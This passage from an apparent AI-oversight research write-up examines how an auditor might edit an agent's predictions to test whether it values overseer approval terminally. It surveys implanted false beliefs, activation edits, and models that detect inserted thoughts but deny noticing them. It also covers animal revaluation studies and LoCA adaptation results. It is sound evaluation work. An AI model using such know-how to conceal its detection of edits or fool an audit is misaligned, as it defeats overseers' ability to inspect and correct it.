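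Early methods of editing language models did badly on both checks. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of several thousand edits with questions about related facts. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince should then also be Nicholas's brother, and the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) should have a brother called Nicholas. Tyka should still be Prince's sister, and his mother should stay the same.

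The scores count only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. ROME and two other methods that change weights averaged between 38% and 66% across the models tested. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the edits preserved only 34–39% of the facts about the edited person or thing that should have stayed the same. Beginning the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better, beating ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model.

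When ROME failed on LLaMA, the model gave its old answer only 20.5% of the time. It avoided answering 45% of the time and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the other 34.5%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a poorly edited agent values approval as it did before, because its critic may be scoring a muddled prediction, which could raise or lower the valuation.

Facts about well-known subjects were harder to change consistently. When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, the logical consequences of an edit followed in 53.8% of cases for randomly chosen subjects but in only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. An overseer's approval is probably similar, since it matters to so much of what an agent does. These models are old, but *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical consequences as the hardest kind of ripple effect.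 It also cites a proposal that an edit is most likely to disturb facts whose internal representations resemble that of the edited fact. For approval, those might include facts about praise and trust, so the auditor should ask about them first.

The link between approval and access is probabilistic, which makes the correct consequences harder to specify. Hase and colleagues dealt with this by training a small language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world. In that world, a person's place of study affects which job they are likely to have but doesn't determine it. The researchers separately applied Bayesian inference to the same sentences to calculate the exact probability the model should assign to each fact after an edit.

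When Hase and colleagues changed where someone had studied, the model learned the new fact every time. But when that change should have altered the person's most likely occupation, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. Its beliefs about other people hardly changed. A similarly edited agent could state correctly that approval doesn't bring access but still expect everything that access used to make possible. Their model had only 83 million parameters, and they say a larger one might do better. An auditor could copy their design by testing an agent in a small simulated company, where the correct probabilities are known.

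They also point out that a language model can express uncertainty in two ways. It can give the sentence "you now have access" a probability of 0.45, or it can write "there is a 45% chance of access". Changing one doesn't necessarily change the other. If the critic reads the world model's text, the auditor has to know which form affects the critic's score. Otherwise, the critic may score an outcome whose probability was edited to 0.45 as if it were certain.

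### Whether the model uses the belief and keeps it

*Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues' comparison of editing methods, examined how deeply models hold implanted beliefs. In one case they trained a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, give safety advice for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Training on documents changed the model's answers even on tasks like these, which never mention the false fact.

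More reasoning didn't consistently weaken the implanted beliefs, even when Qwen3-32B had up to about 1,200 tokens to think and was told to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. In one transcript, the model brought up the common advice of 350°F and still chose 450°F. Once it had settled on an answer, true or false, it rarely changed it. An auditor might learn more from many separate runs than from one long one, because the outcome depends on which belief comes up first.

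Slocum and colleagues also looked for internal differences between implanted and genuine beliefs. Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true, but probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods caught most of them, missing only the most plausible. One such probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the facts. But if an agent in the approval test represents the loss of access partly as a hypothetical, its critic may give that loss too little weight, and the remaining valuation will look too much like terminal value. Slocum and colleagues also studied isolated facts, whereas a belief about approval belongs to a large set of beliefs about people.

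The third check can conflict with the second. Slocum and colleagues put a special tag before each training document and mixed in ordinary web text, so that the model wouldn't bring up the implanted fact when it was irrelevant. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, an Apollo Research team removed the tag, and sometimes left out the web text too, to make models use the fact. When a reader asked about side effects, the team ran two general ability tests on some of its models and found that performance had dropped. An agent trained this way might reliably use its new belief about access, but also think about permissions whenever anyone mentions approval.

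In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid retraining a model for every new belief. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then put a new false fact there and tested whether the model treated it as something it knew. An answer counted only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the proportion of answers that counted rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

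This would suit a prediction edit because the auditor could switch a belief on and off by changing a line of text. If the world model and the critic have separate prompts, the auditor could add the line only to the world model's. The method also kept most of the model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, such as a fictitious river. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost that ability. They therefore fail the second check, and an auditor who asked only about approval could miss this.

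However, the beliefs were not as deep as those from ordinary document training, and they gave way more often when a user insisted they were wrong. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger reduced these citations in smaller models with further training, but they warn that this makes the measure harder to trust, since a model may learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more deeply.

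To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers translated activations from the model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many of these terms when it read a false fact, but the trained model produced few. The researchers don't claim that the method creates belief in facts about the model's own situation, because they measured only behaviour for those facts. Whether approval will give the agent access is a fact about the agent's own situation.

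### Activations outside their normal range

An edited agent could pass all four checks in one situation and fail them in another. Grant and colleagues show how this can happen when an intervention pushes activations outside their normal range. In a small artificial network, they changed the output from class B to class A by adding the average difference between the two classes. In one of their two test cases, the change worked only because it switched on a unit that no natural example had activated. Normally, a context signal below 1 could never make this network choose a third class, C. After the intervention, any signal above 0.75 was enough to make it choose C.

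They call this a dormant change because its effect is visible only in some contexts. In the approval test, the valuation might fall by the expected 6.3 in the scenario the auditor tried, but by a quite different amount with another overseer or a harder task. The auditor can't test every context, but can at least vary the overseer, the task and the stage at which approval arrives.

The auditor also needs to know whether the change in valuation depends on the unusual activations. To test this directly, Liu and Chen propose recording the range of each later neuron's activation during normal runs that end in the same answer, then repeating the edited run with every neuron held within its range. If most of the effect disappears, it came from activity that doesn't normally occur. For approval, the normal runs would be ones in which the agent had good reason to expect no access. The test works well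 for individual neurons but misses the unusual combinations mentioned earlier.

The same test raised doubts about some results in an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen searched for a direction that would switch the model's choice between "is" and "are", without letting the search use the direction that normally carries this information. Of the 154 successes, 49 depended on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen call these 49 only candidates for a wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the true one. Full patches from natural runs produced no such cases at the same place in the network, which is a good reason to prefer full patches.

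Keeping the whole network close to its normal activity during the search can also help. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty helped less when the search had to avoid the genuine signal. The search then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

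Nadaf's software for reward models flags activations that lie far from normal. It classes a flagged patch as harmful if the patch changes the score by at least a tenth of the original difference between two answers. That rule is too strict for a prediction edit, which ought to change the score a lot if the agent values access. The default threshold for flagging is a distance of 2 from the average, but normal distances grow with the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, the distance would typically be about 64 unless the software rescales it. The auditor should set the threshold using unedited runs that were not used to calculate the average.

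### Whether the model notices the edit

An agent may notice that someone has edited its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, sometimes did. The researchers told the model that they might insert a "thought" by adding a vector to its activations. When they inserted the concept of capital letters, the model reported an inserted thought before the concept had affected its text, and then identified the concept.

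*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied this ability in open models, mainly Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts. In the standard test, the model detected some of the insertions and never reported one when there was none. The ability appeared after the model was trained on people's preferences between answers. Before that training, it reported an insertion about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Removing the internal direction that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Models may therefore detect more insertions than they ordinarily report.

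In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied that anyone had inserted a concept earlier in the conversation, even though its activations contained clear signs of detection. Those signs weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, reported detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. So an auditor can't rely on an agent's answer that it noticed nothing.

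An agent that notices an edit might dismiss the new prediction as foreign, which would leave its valuation unchanged and make approval look like an end in itself. Or it might become wary of the whole situation and value everything in it less. These experiments don't show how often either would happen, because they inserted strong, isolated concepts and the prompts usually specified what to look for. The model detected the concepts less reliably when asked only whether it noticed anything unusual.

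The auditor can estimate the effect of noticing the edit by inserting an irrelevant concept, such as a particular printer, that the agent detects about as often as it detects the edit. If this alone changes approval's advantage, noticing is part of the explanation. Smaller edits should also be harder to detect, because the internal features that respond to insertions respond more strongly to larger ones. This may be another reason to set both probabilities to 0.45, which changes each prediction by 0.35, rather than to 0.1, which changes one prediction by 0.7.

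These findings may not apply to edits made by training on documents, because those edits insert nothing while the agent runs. Slocum and colleagues report that beliefs implanted this way persisted even when models knew about the technique.

### Brief and lasting edits

The coherence an edit needs depends on how long it lasts. An edit to one rollout only has to produce a believable imagined future, because the agent never acts on it and the edit ends with the rollout. The auditor should check that the remaining steps are consistent with the change, for example that the agent doesn't write to the server two steps after failing to get permission. It hardly matters whether the agent would defend the belief in an argument, unless the critic reasons at length before scoring.

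A brief edit can still conflict with the agent's memory. Suppose a language-model critic reads a history in which approval led to access 20 times, followed by an edited prediction that permissions are unchanged. It may reasonably treat this as a delay and give the state a high score because access should arrive the next day. The auditor could extend the rollout past the next day, or remove the earlier episodes from the history in both the edited and unedited runs.

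Retraining Dreamer's critic requires a more consistent edit, because it has to hold across thousands of rollouts. If the edit fails in a fifth of them, the average predicted chance of access after approval is 0.24 instead of 0.1. The critic would then learn an advantage of 1.26 for approval, even if the agent wanted approval only as a means.

An edit that lasts while the agent works in its real environment has to pass all four checks and also withstand new evidence. The environment hasn't changed, so approval still brings access 80% of the time. Each time it does, the odds shift towards the old belief of 0.8 by a factor of 8 if the edited belief is 0.1, but by only about 1.8 if it is 0.45. If the agent started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the edited belief, it would favour the old one after three such events in a row for 0.1, or eight for 0.45. The auditor can avoid this by ending each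 episode once the overseer has approved the work, before the agent learns whether access follows.

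## How animals and people revalue things when predicted consequences change

For decades, psychologists have changed what animals and people expect and then checked whether their valuations change too. One aim is to separate stored values from inferred values, which a subject estimates from its current knowledge of the environment (Jones, Esber and colleagues, 2012, *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*). A rat that presses a lever for sugar may expect sugar and want it, or it may press because pressing has been rewarded in the past. An auditor has the same difficulty telling which kind of value drives an agent that seeks approval. The experiments offer ways to distinguish the two, and they show that one subject can hold both at once.

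### Changing an outcome's worth or the link to it

Outcome devaluation makes a reward less attractive and leaves the subject's predictions alone. Balleine and Dickinson (1998) ran a well-known version with rats, which Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014), in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, describe. It has three steps:

1. The rats learn two actions, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain. One earns sucrose and the other earns food pellets.
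2. The experimenters let the rats eat their fill of one food, which makes that food less desirable but not the other.
3. The rats choose between the two actions, and neither action delivers anything.

The rats clearly preferred the action that had earned the food they had not just eaten. No food arrived during the test, so they could not have learned then that one action now led to a less appealing food. They must have combined their knowledge of which action earned which food with how much they now wanted each food.

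Contingency degradation breaks the link between an action and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. Balleine and Dickinson again trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain for different foods. They then changed the delivery of one food so that a rat was equally likely to get it whether or not it performed the action that used to earn it. The rats did less of that action in particular.

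*The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior in a Rat Model of ADHD* describes a similar procedure. On average, one press in 20 on the first lever earned a pellet, and each second without a press had a 5% chance of bringing a free one. Free pellets of the same flavour also arrived in separate sessions with a second lever, which earned a different flavour. A drop in pressing on the first lever alone would mean that the rats had noticed that its pellets no longer depended on pressing, whereas if free food merely distracted them, they should have pressed both levers less.

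In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, Balleine defines the link between action and outcome as broken when the outcome is equally probable with and without the action. For approval, that means raising the chance of access without approval from 0.1 to 0.8. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention requires the same edit. If experimenters make the outcome more probable without the action than with it, animals give up the action even faster. Similarly, in the worked example, raising the chance of access without approval above 0.8 made approval look undesirable.

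Contingency degradation therefore matches a prediction edit more closely. In the worked example, either procedure should reduce approval's advantage from 6.3 to 0 if the agent wants approval only as a means. But to make access worthless, the auditor would have to change the critic or the reward function, which the test is supposed to leave unchanged.

The match is not exact, because rats learn over several days that the link is broken, in an environment that the experimenters have changed. Rats that keep getting free sucrose may also tire of it, so the experiment could change how much they value sucrose as well as the link. Editing a prediction avoids this second problem because the edit doesn't give the agent any reward.

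### Two kinds of control in one animal

The amount of practice affects the results of both tests. According to Balleine, a recently learned action is sensitive to changes in the outcome's worth and in the link between action and outcome, while a well-practised one is insensitive to both. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested sensitivity to worth by letting mice drink one flavour of a nutritional drink for 45 minutes, then measuring how often they pressed a lever that no longer delivered anything. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking another.

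A practised rat may still know what the lever does, even when it presses out of habit. Balleine describes experiments in which researchers inactivated parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Inactivating the dorsomedial part immediately made the rats' actions habitual, while inactivating the dorsolateral part immediately made habitual actions sensitive to their consequences again. Balleine concludes that the habitual and consequence-sensitive processes seem to be always active and to compete for control. A rat that ignores devaluation may therefore still hold an up-to-date valuation that doesn't control its behaviour.

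The circumstances of the test can also determine whether behavior is habitual or deliberate. Rats that press a lever out of habit quickly become more deliberate when pressing brings something unpleasant, much as a driver on a familiar road does after noticing a police car.

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually treat a habit as a stored value. In Balleine's account, a habit is a link from a situation to a response, formed by past reinforcement, with no estimate of the response's outcome. Researchers can't tell which description is right from how often a rat presses a lever. An auditor can avoid some of this ambiguity by reading the critic's valuation directly instead of inferring it from the agent's behavior.

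### Disrupting the predictive link in the brain

In sensory preconditioning, a cue gains value that it could only have got through a prediction. Rats first hear sound A followed by sound B, and sound C followed by sound D, with no reward. They then learn that B brings food and D does not. When A and C are later played alone, the rats go to the food cup more for A than for C, although neither sound has ever come with food. The natural explanation is that A makes them expect B, and B makes them expect food.

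When Jones and colleagues inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, during the final test, the rats lost their extra response to A but responded to B as usual (summarised by Sadacca, Wied and colleagues, 2018, in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference in a sensory preconditioning task*). B had been paired directly with food, so a stored value was enough. The rats had to infer A's value, and they couldn't do so without this region.

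That result left open whether the orbitofrontal cortex holds the link between A and B or only calculates a value at the end from links held elsewhere. To find out, Sadacca and colleagues recorded 266 neurons in 21 rats during the first phase, before any sound had a value. A neuron's responses to A and B were strongly correlated, at 0.74, compared with 0.16 for C and B, which were never paired. By the second day, a program used to identify sounds from the neurons' activity was more likely to mistake a sound for its partner. The region was already representing the pairs in this phase, although recordings alone can't show that the rats later relied on this activity.

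Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex during cue-cue learning* by silencing orbitofrontal neurons while the rats learned the pairs. In 21 rats, a virus gave these neurons a protein that silences them under light. Another 22 rats received the same virus without that protein. Both groups got the light from half a second before each pair of sounds until the pair ended. The rats heard each pair 12 times over two days and got no light in any later phase.

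Both groups then learned equally well that sucrose pellets followed B. In the final test, Hart and colleagues measured the share of time each rat spent in the food port during each 10-second sound, minus the share in the 10 seconds before it. The control rats responded more to A than to C, but the rats with silenced neurons did not. Silencing the neurons had removed the inferred value of A without weakening the value of B.

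This is the closest biological case to intervening on the predictive link itself. The sounds still came in the same pairs, and the food was worth as much as before, but the rats either did not learn the link from A to B or learned it in a form they could not use. In the approval example, A corresponds to approval and B to access.

The evidence is not overwhelming. The control group's difference in responding to A and C was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and so was the difference between the groups on this measure (p = 0.04). The silenced rats did not respond more to A than to C, but their average responding to the two sounds was almost the same as the control group's. The silenced rats may have treated A and C as interchangeable. Hart and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause, partly because rats without a working orbitofrontal cortex can tell cues apart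 in other tasks, but they cannot formally rule it out. They silenced the neurons only during the sounds, so they can't say whether activity at other times also matters.

The orbitofrontal cortex may not be the only region that stores the link. According to the review *Neural Substrates of Incidental Associations and Mediated Learning*, silencing the retrosplenial cortex during the first phase also prevented the later inference but left direct learning about reward intact. The brain-imaging study *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference* found that, in people, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, both learned neutral pairs, but only the orbitofrontal cortex carried information about the outcomes that cues predicted.

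The response to A apparently depended on expecting food that the rat still wanted, rather than on a value stored for A itself. A might have acquired a stored value if B reminded the rat of A while the rat was learning that B brings food. Hart and colleagues checked this with 13 of the control rats. They gave some of them an aversion to the pellets by injecting lithium chloride, which causes nausea, straight after the rats had eaten. The others had the injections and the pellets on different days. When A next sounded, the rats with the aversion responded less during the first two trials, and both groups soon stopped responding after that. A stored value should have left some response that devaluation could not remove, but they saw no sign of one.

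Hart and colleagues stopped a link from forming before either sound had any value, whereas an auditor editing predictions would remove a link that the agent had long used. By then the critic may have stored a value for approval, and changing the link would not erase that value.

### Predictions that are themselves out of date

Stored values and full planning are not the only possibilities. An agent can store its long-run predictions and combine them with current rewards when it needs a value. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the stored predictions a successor representation. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, a situation's value is then

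$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\, r(s')$$

where $M(s,s')$ is how much time the agent expects to spend in situation $s'$ after starting from $s$, with later visits discounted. If $P$ is the table of one-step probabilities under the agent's present policy, then

$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \cdots$$

An agent that has stored $M$ can revalue everything as soon as a reward changes, because it only has to replace $r$. It adjusts more slowly when $P$ changes. As *Reward Bases* describes, the agent learns $M$ from experience and updates the entries for a situation when it passes through that situation. Until then, its long-run predictions still reflect the old transitions.

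In the worked example, access counts as a reward of 10 on arrival. The stored prediction is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ with approval and $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ without it, so the advantage of approval is again $10 \times (0.72 - 0.09) = 6.3$. If access becomes worthless, the advantage falls to 0 at once. If approval stops bringing access, the stored 0.72 does not change, so the advantage stays at 6.3.

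| Why approval has an advantage of 6.3 | After access loses its worth | After approval stops bringing access |
|---|---|---|
| Means to access, by planning | 0 | 0 |
| Means to access, by successor representation | 0 | 6.3 at first |
| Stored value | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| End in itself | 6.3 | 6.3 |

An agent of this kind would pass a devaluation test but fail a test of the link. An agent that responds to devaluation therefore may not respond to a prediction edit.

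Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the type of task. Suppose that picture 1 leads to picture 3 and then picture 5, which pays $10, while picture 2 leads to 4 and then 6, which pays $1. Participants learn both sequences. They then see only the later parts, starting from pictures 3 and 4, with one of two changes:

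- Changed rewards: picture 5 now pays $1 and picture 6 pays $10.
- Changed transitions: picture 3 now leads to 6 and picture 4 leads to 5, but 5 still pays $10 and 6 still pays $1.

Finally, participants choose between pictures 1 and 2. A planner should switch from 1 to 2 after either change. Someone who relies on a successor representation should switch after the rewards change but not after the transitions change, because they have not seen picture 1 again and still associate it with picture 5.

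In two studies, Momennejad and colleagues found that people had more difficulty adjusting to changed transitions than to changed rewards, as the successor representation predicts. They describe this as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". A person can predict consequences out of habit while remaining quite flexible about what things are worth.

A planner could show a similar pattern if it learned new rewards faster than new transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a related task and included such a planner in its simulations, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. An auditor has to consider the same explanation when a valuation doesn't change, because the agent may simply not have learned the new prediction.

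Time may help with either problem. People can apparently revise some valuations between an experience and a choice by replaying remembered events, as *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* argues. So a valuation that seems fixed right after a consequence changes might still shift after a rest, much as Dreamer's critic would shift after training on new rollouts.

### Telling people that the shocks will stop

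Experimenters can change people's predictions by telling them what will happen. In a typical experiment, participants learn that one picture comes before an electric shock and another does not. The experimenter then announces that there will be no more shocks. Psychologists call this instructed extinction, and it resembles a prediction edit because the expectation changes before the participant sees the picture again.

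Luck and Lipp (2015), in *A potential pathway to the relapse of fear*, gave this instruction and removed the electrode that delivered the shocks. They measured sweating in one experiment and the startle reflex in another, and in both, participants continuously rated how pleasant the pictures were. The extra physical reaction to the threatening picture shrank immediately, but participants still disliked it. To check whether participants were just giving the expected answers, Luck and Lipp described the experiment to a separate group and asked what would happen. This group predicted the reverse, that the dislike would fade and the physical reactions would continue.

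The finding about dislike is less secure than the one about sweating. FORRT's record for the study lists one successful replication, by the same researchers. In *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison with 120 students in three equal groups. One group heard nothing about the shocks ending, one heard that they would end, and one heard this and also had the electrode removed. The pictures were two faces with neutral expressions.

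Instructions immediately lowered the sweating response to both faces. Startle took longer to fade, staying above its final level through the fifth trial without instructions, the third with instructions, and the second with instructions and the electrode removed. The instructions had no statistically significant effect on how much participants disliked the threatening face. But a Bayesian analysis, which can also weigh evidence for no effect, weakly favoured a difference in dislike between instructed and uninstructed participants, by factors of about 2.3 to 2.6. Wendt and colleagues collected ratings only after each phase, so they could have missed a brief effect.

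The second day of the experiment gives clearer evidence that one person can hold conflicting responses. Participants returned 24 hours later and saw the faces again, at first without the electrode. They must have known that no shock was possible, and they no longer sweated more at one face than the other. Yet they still startled slightly more at the face that had once come before shocks. The previous day's instructions had little effect on this difference.

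Brain imaging also suggests that instructions don't affect every learning system. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, one picture came before a shock 30% of the time, and the researchers changed which picture it was three times. They told some participants about each change and left others to find out for themselves. The instructions affected learning in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex but not in the amygdala, a region involved in responses to threat.

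An auditor's result could therefore depend on which response is measured. Sweating, startle and ratings all reflect how someone responds to the same face, but only sweating closely followed the new expectation. It is not obvious which of them a critic's score resembles.

### What an unchanged valuation means

When a rat or a person in these experiments understands the change but keeps the old valuation, it is usually reasonable to call the value stored. The experimenters chose a lever, a sound or a face that had meant little to the subject, and they supplied the food or shocks that gave it value. If a participant still dislikes a neutral face after the threat has gone, the dislike comes from those shocks rather than from an earlier dislike of the face for its own sake.

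An auditor rarely knows that much about how an agent came to value approval. If the agent still values approval after the edit, that could be a remnant of past access or a terminal value. The animal experiments can't show what a terminal value would look like, because none of them removed the consequences of something the subject also valued innately. For example, none tested whether a hungry rat would still want sucrose if it expected no nourishment from it.

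The comparison also fails because an artificial critic's habit-like behavior comes from its design rather than from practice. In a rat, an action can begin as goal-directed and become habitual over weeks. Dreamer's critic would at first give the same values after a prediction changed, even if its training had barely begun, whereas a critic that takes the predicted text as input receives the new prediction every time, however long it has trained. The auditor can work out much of this from the agent's design before making any edit.

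Finally, contingency degradation gives every learning system in the animal's brain a chance to adjust. The rat experiences the free pellets for days, so its stored values can change along with its predictions. If it still keeps pressing, its habit must be strong enough to withstand contrary evidence. A prediction edit changes only the world model, so an unchanged critic score just after the edit doesn't show that a stored value is strong. Even a weak one would produce the same result, because the critic has received no contrary evidence.

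## Whether trained critics follow their world models

Editing a prediction can reveal instrumental value only if the critic's valuation depends on the world model's current predictions. A critic can lack this dependence even when the agent has a good world model. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers found evidence of this by changing the value of one outcome and testing whether several agents changed their behavior.

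### The Local Change Adaptation test

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, modelled on experiments that detect planning in people and animals. The agent gets a reward only when it reaches one of two terminal states, T1 or T2. The reward at T2 is always 2, while the reward at T1 starts at 4 and later drops to 1. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent that crosses it can't leave the area around T1 until the episode ends.

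The test has three phases:

1. T1 pays 4, and the agent trains from starting points all over the environment until it does about as well as possible.
2. T1 pays 1, and the agent starts every episode inside the zone around T1. It can discover the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. T1 still pays 1, and the agent trains from starting points everywhere again.

Nobody tells the agent that the reward has changed. Suppose it is 10 steps from T1 and 15 steps from T2, and the discount is 0.97 per step. In phase 1, going to T1 is worth $4 \times 0.97^{10} = 2.95$ and going to T2 is worth $2 \times 0.97^{15} = 1.27$. After the change, going to T1 from the same place is worth 0.74, so the agent should go to T2 instead. But it hasn't been in that place since the change, so to choose correctly it has to combine the new reward with what it already knew about the routes.

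The original version measured how much extra training the agent needed in phase 3:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of test runs that end at T2 in the $i$-th evaluation, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that has already changed course when phase 3 begins scores 0.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified this evaluation. Most learners eventually adapt once they have access to the whole environment again, so the amount of training they need in phase 3 isn't very informative. The new version compares the agent's average return in phase 2, from starting points across the whole environment, with the best possible return. An agent counts as adaptive if it comes close to the best possible return in both phase 1 and phase 2.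 If it never mastered phase 1, the result is inconclusive.

LoCA changes a reward rather than what leads to what, and the agent learns of the change through experience, so it is not a prediction edit. It is closer to the devaluation experiments with rats than to the ones that broke the link between an action and its outcome. LoCA also measures where the agent goes instead of reading the critic's score, so an agent can fail because its world model never learned the new reward, because its critic didn't take the new reward into account, or because its actor didn't follow the critic. The results are evidence about how readily valuations respond to changed consequences, but each failure needs to be examined to find which part caused it.

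### The results from 2020 and 2022

Van Seijen and colleagues first tested a planner that used its world model to recalculate the value of every square in a small grid. Its regret was 0, even when they made it learn the model ten times more slowly. The test therefore doesn't penalise an agent for learning slowly, as long as its valuations follow what it has learned.

They then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to climb a hill. T1 was at the top, and the cart reached T2 by coming almost to rest at the bottom. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of about 2,240 training steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), which has no world model. MuZero had made some use of what it learned near T1, but it still needed to revisit the rest of the environment. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer that chooses actions by comparing imagined action sequences,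 couldn't solve the task.

Wan and colleagues showed how small a difference in design can matter. They built three agents that stored their predictions and values in tables, and ran them in a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction:

| Agent | What its world model predicts | Which value it updates at each step | Adapted in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | One step ahead | That of a state chosen at random | Yes |
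| mb-1-c | One step ahead | That of the state it is in | No |
| mb-2-r | Two steps ahead | That of a state chosen at random | No |

All three learned the original task about equally well, so an auditor could not have predicted the failures from their phase 1 performance. In phase 2, the two agents that failed did even worse than Sarsa(λ), which kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. The two agents mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Partly updated values can therefore produce behaviour that fits neither the old reward nor the new one.

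Wan and colleagues tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to hold its tip over one of two targets. In one condition, each agent kept all its stored episodes from phase 1. In the other, they cleared the store at the start of phase 2 and refilled it with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither agent adapted in either condition. When DreamerV2 kept its old episodes, it stayed with the worse target even after much longer training in phase 3.

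### What the four failure modes would do to an edit

Wan and colleagues trace these results to four failure modes. Each could also mislead an auditor who edits a prediction, though not always in the same direction.

The first affects agents that update a state's value only while they are in that state, as mb-1-c does. In phase 2, this agent's world model had the right reward for T1 and the right routes to it, but the values of distant squares did not change. Suppose such an agent wants approval only because it leads to access, and has stored a value of 7.2 for approval. After the edit, looking one step ahead from approval would show that access is now unlikely. But the agent decides whether to do careful work one step before approval, and there it would still use the stored 7.2. An auditor who read that number would wrongly conclude that the agent values approval for its own sake.

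Wan and colleagues think that a similar problem partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero records the value that its search calculates at each step of an episode, and later trains its value function towards those numbers. In phase 2 the recorded values for places outside the zone never changed, so the value function didn't either. Further training on the same records after a prediction edit would therefore teach MuZero the old values again. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains MuZero's reanalyse procedure, which reruns the search on old episodes with the latest network. An auditor should use reanalyse after the edit and check that the search looks far enough ahead. The MuZero agents in the 2020 test looked three or five steps ahead. If access usually arrives ten steps after approval, such a short search stops before reaching it and relies on the value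 function's estimate instead.

In the second failure mode, the world model's predictions implicitly depend on the old policy. The agent mb-2-r predicts where it will be in two steps from only its current state and next action. The model doesn't receive the second action as input, so its predictions reflect what the agent usually did on that step during training. After T1 lost most of its reward, the predictions were still based on the agent heading for T1 on the second step.

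The same assumption can distort the result of an edit. Suppose that the auditor sets the chance of access to 0 with and without approval, and that an agent without access can do another job worth 3. Without approval, the agent's old habit is to take that job, and a two-step model predicts that it will. With approval, its old habit is to log in to the server, so the edited model predicts only a failed login. The model therefore leaves out $0.9^2 \times 3 = 2.43$ of value, but only in the case with approval. An agent with a terminal value of 2 would appear to have an advantage of −0.43. A one-step model would avoid this error because it lets the agent choose again after it finds it has no access.

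MuZero's model predicts one step at a time, but it has a milder form of the problem. He et al. trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple control tasks and games, and compared the rewards their models predicted for various policies with the real rewards. The predictions were less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero's search reduces the effect of these errors by favouring familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. After an edit, that preference would keep the search close to what the agent did when approval still brought access.

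The third failure mode comes from a large store of old experience. DreamerV2 trained its world model on a mix of episodes in which T1 gave a reward of 4 and episodes in which it gave 1, and its prediction was too high. In a later experiment with the same arm, the predicted reward was about 2.5. An auditor who edits a world model and then lets it keep training on its stored episodes should expect the old prediction to return, since those episodes record approval leading to access. Altering only some of the records isn't enough. If half of the approval episodes still showed the old pattern, approval would keep about half of its advantage, and that half would look like terminal value. The simplest precaution is to stop training the world model after the edit.

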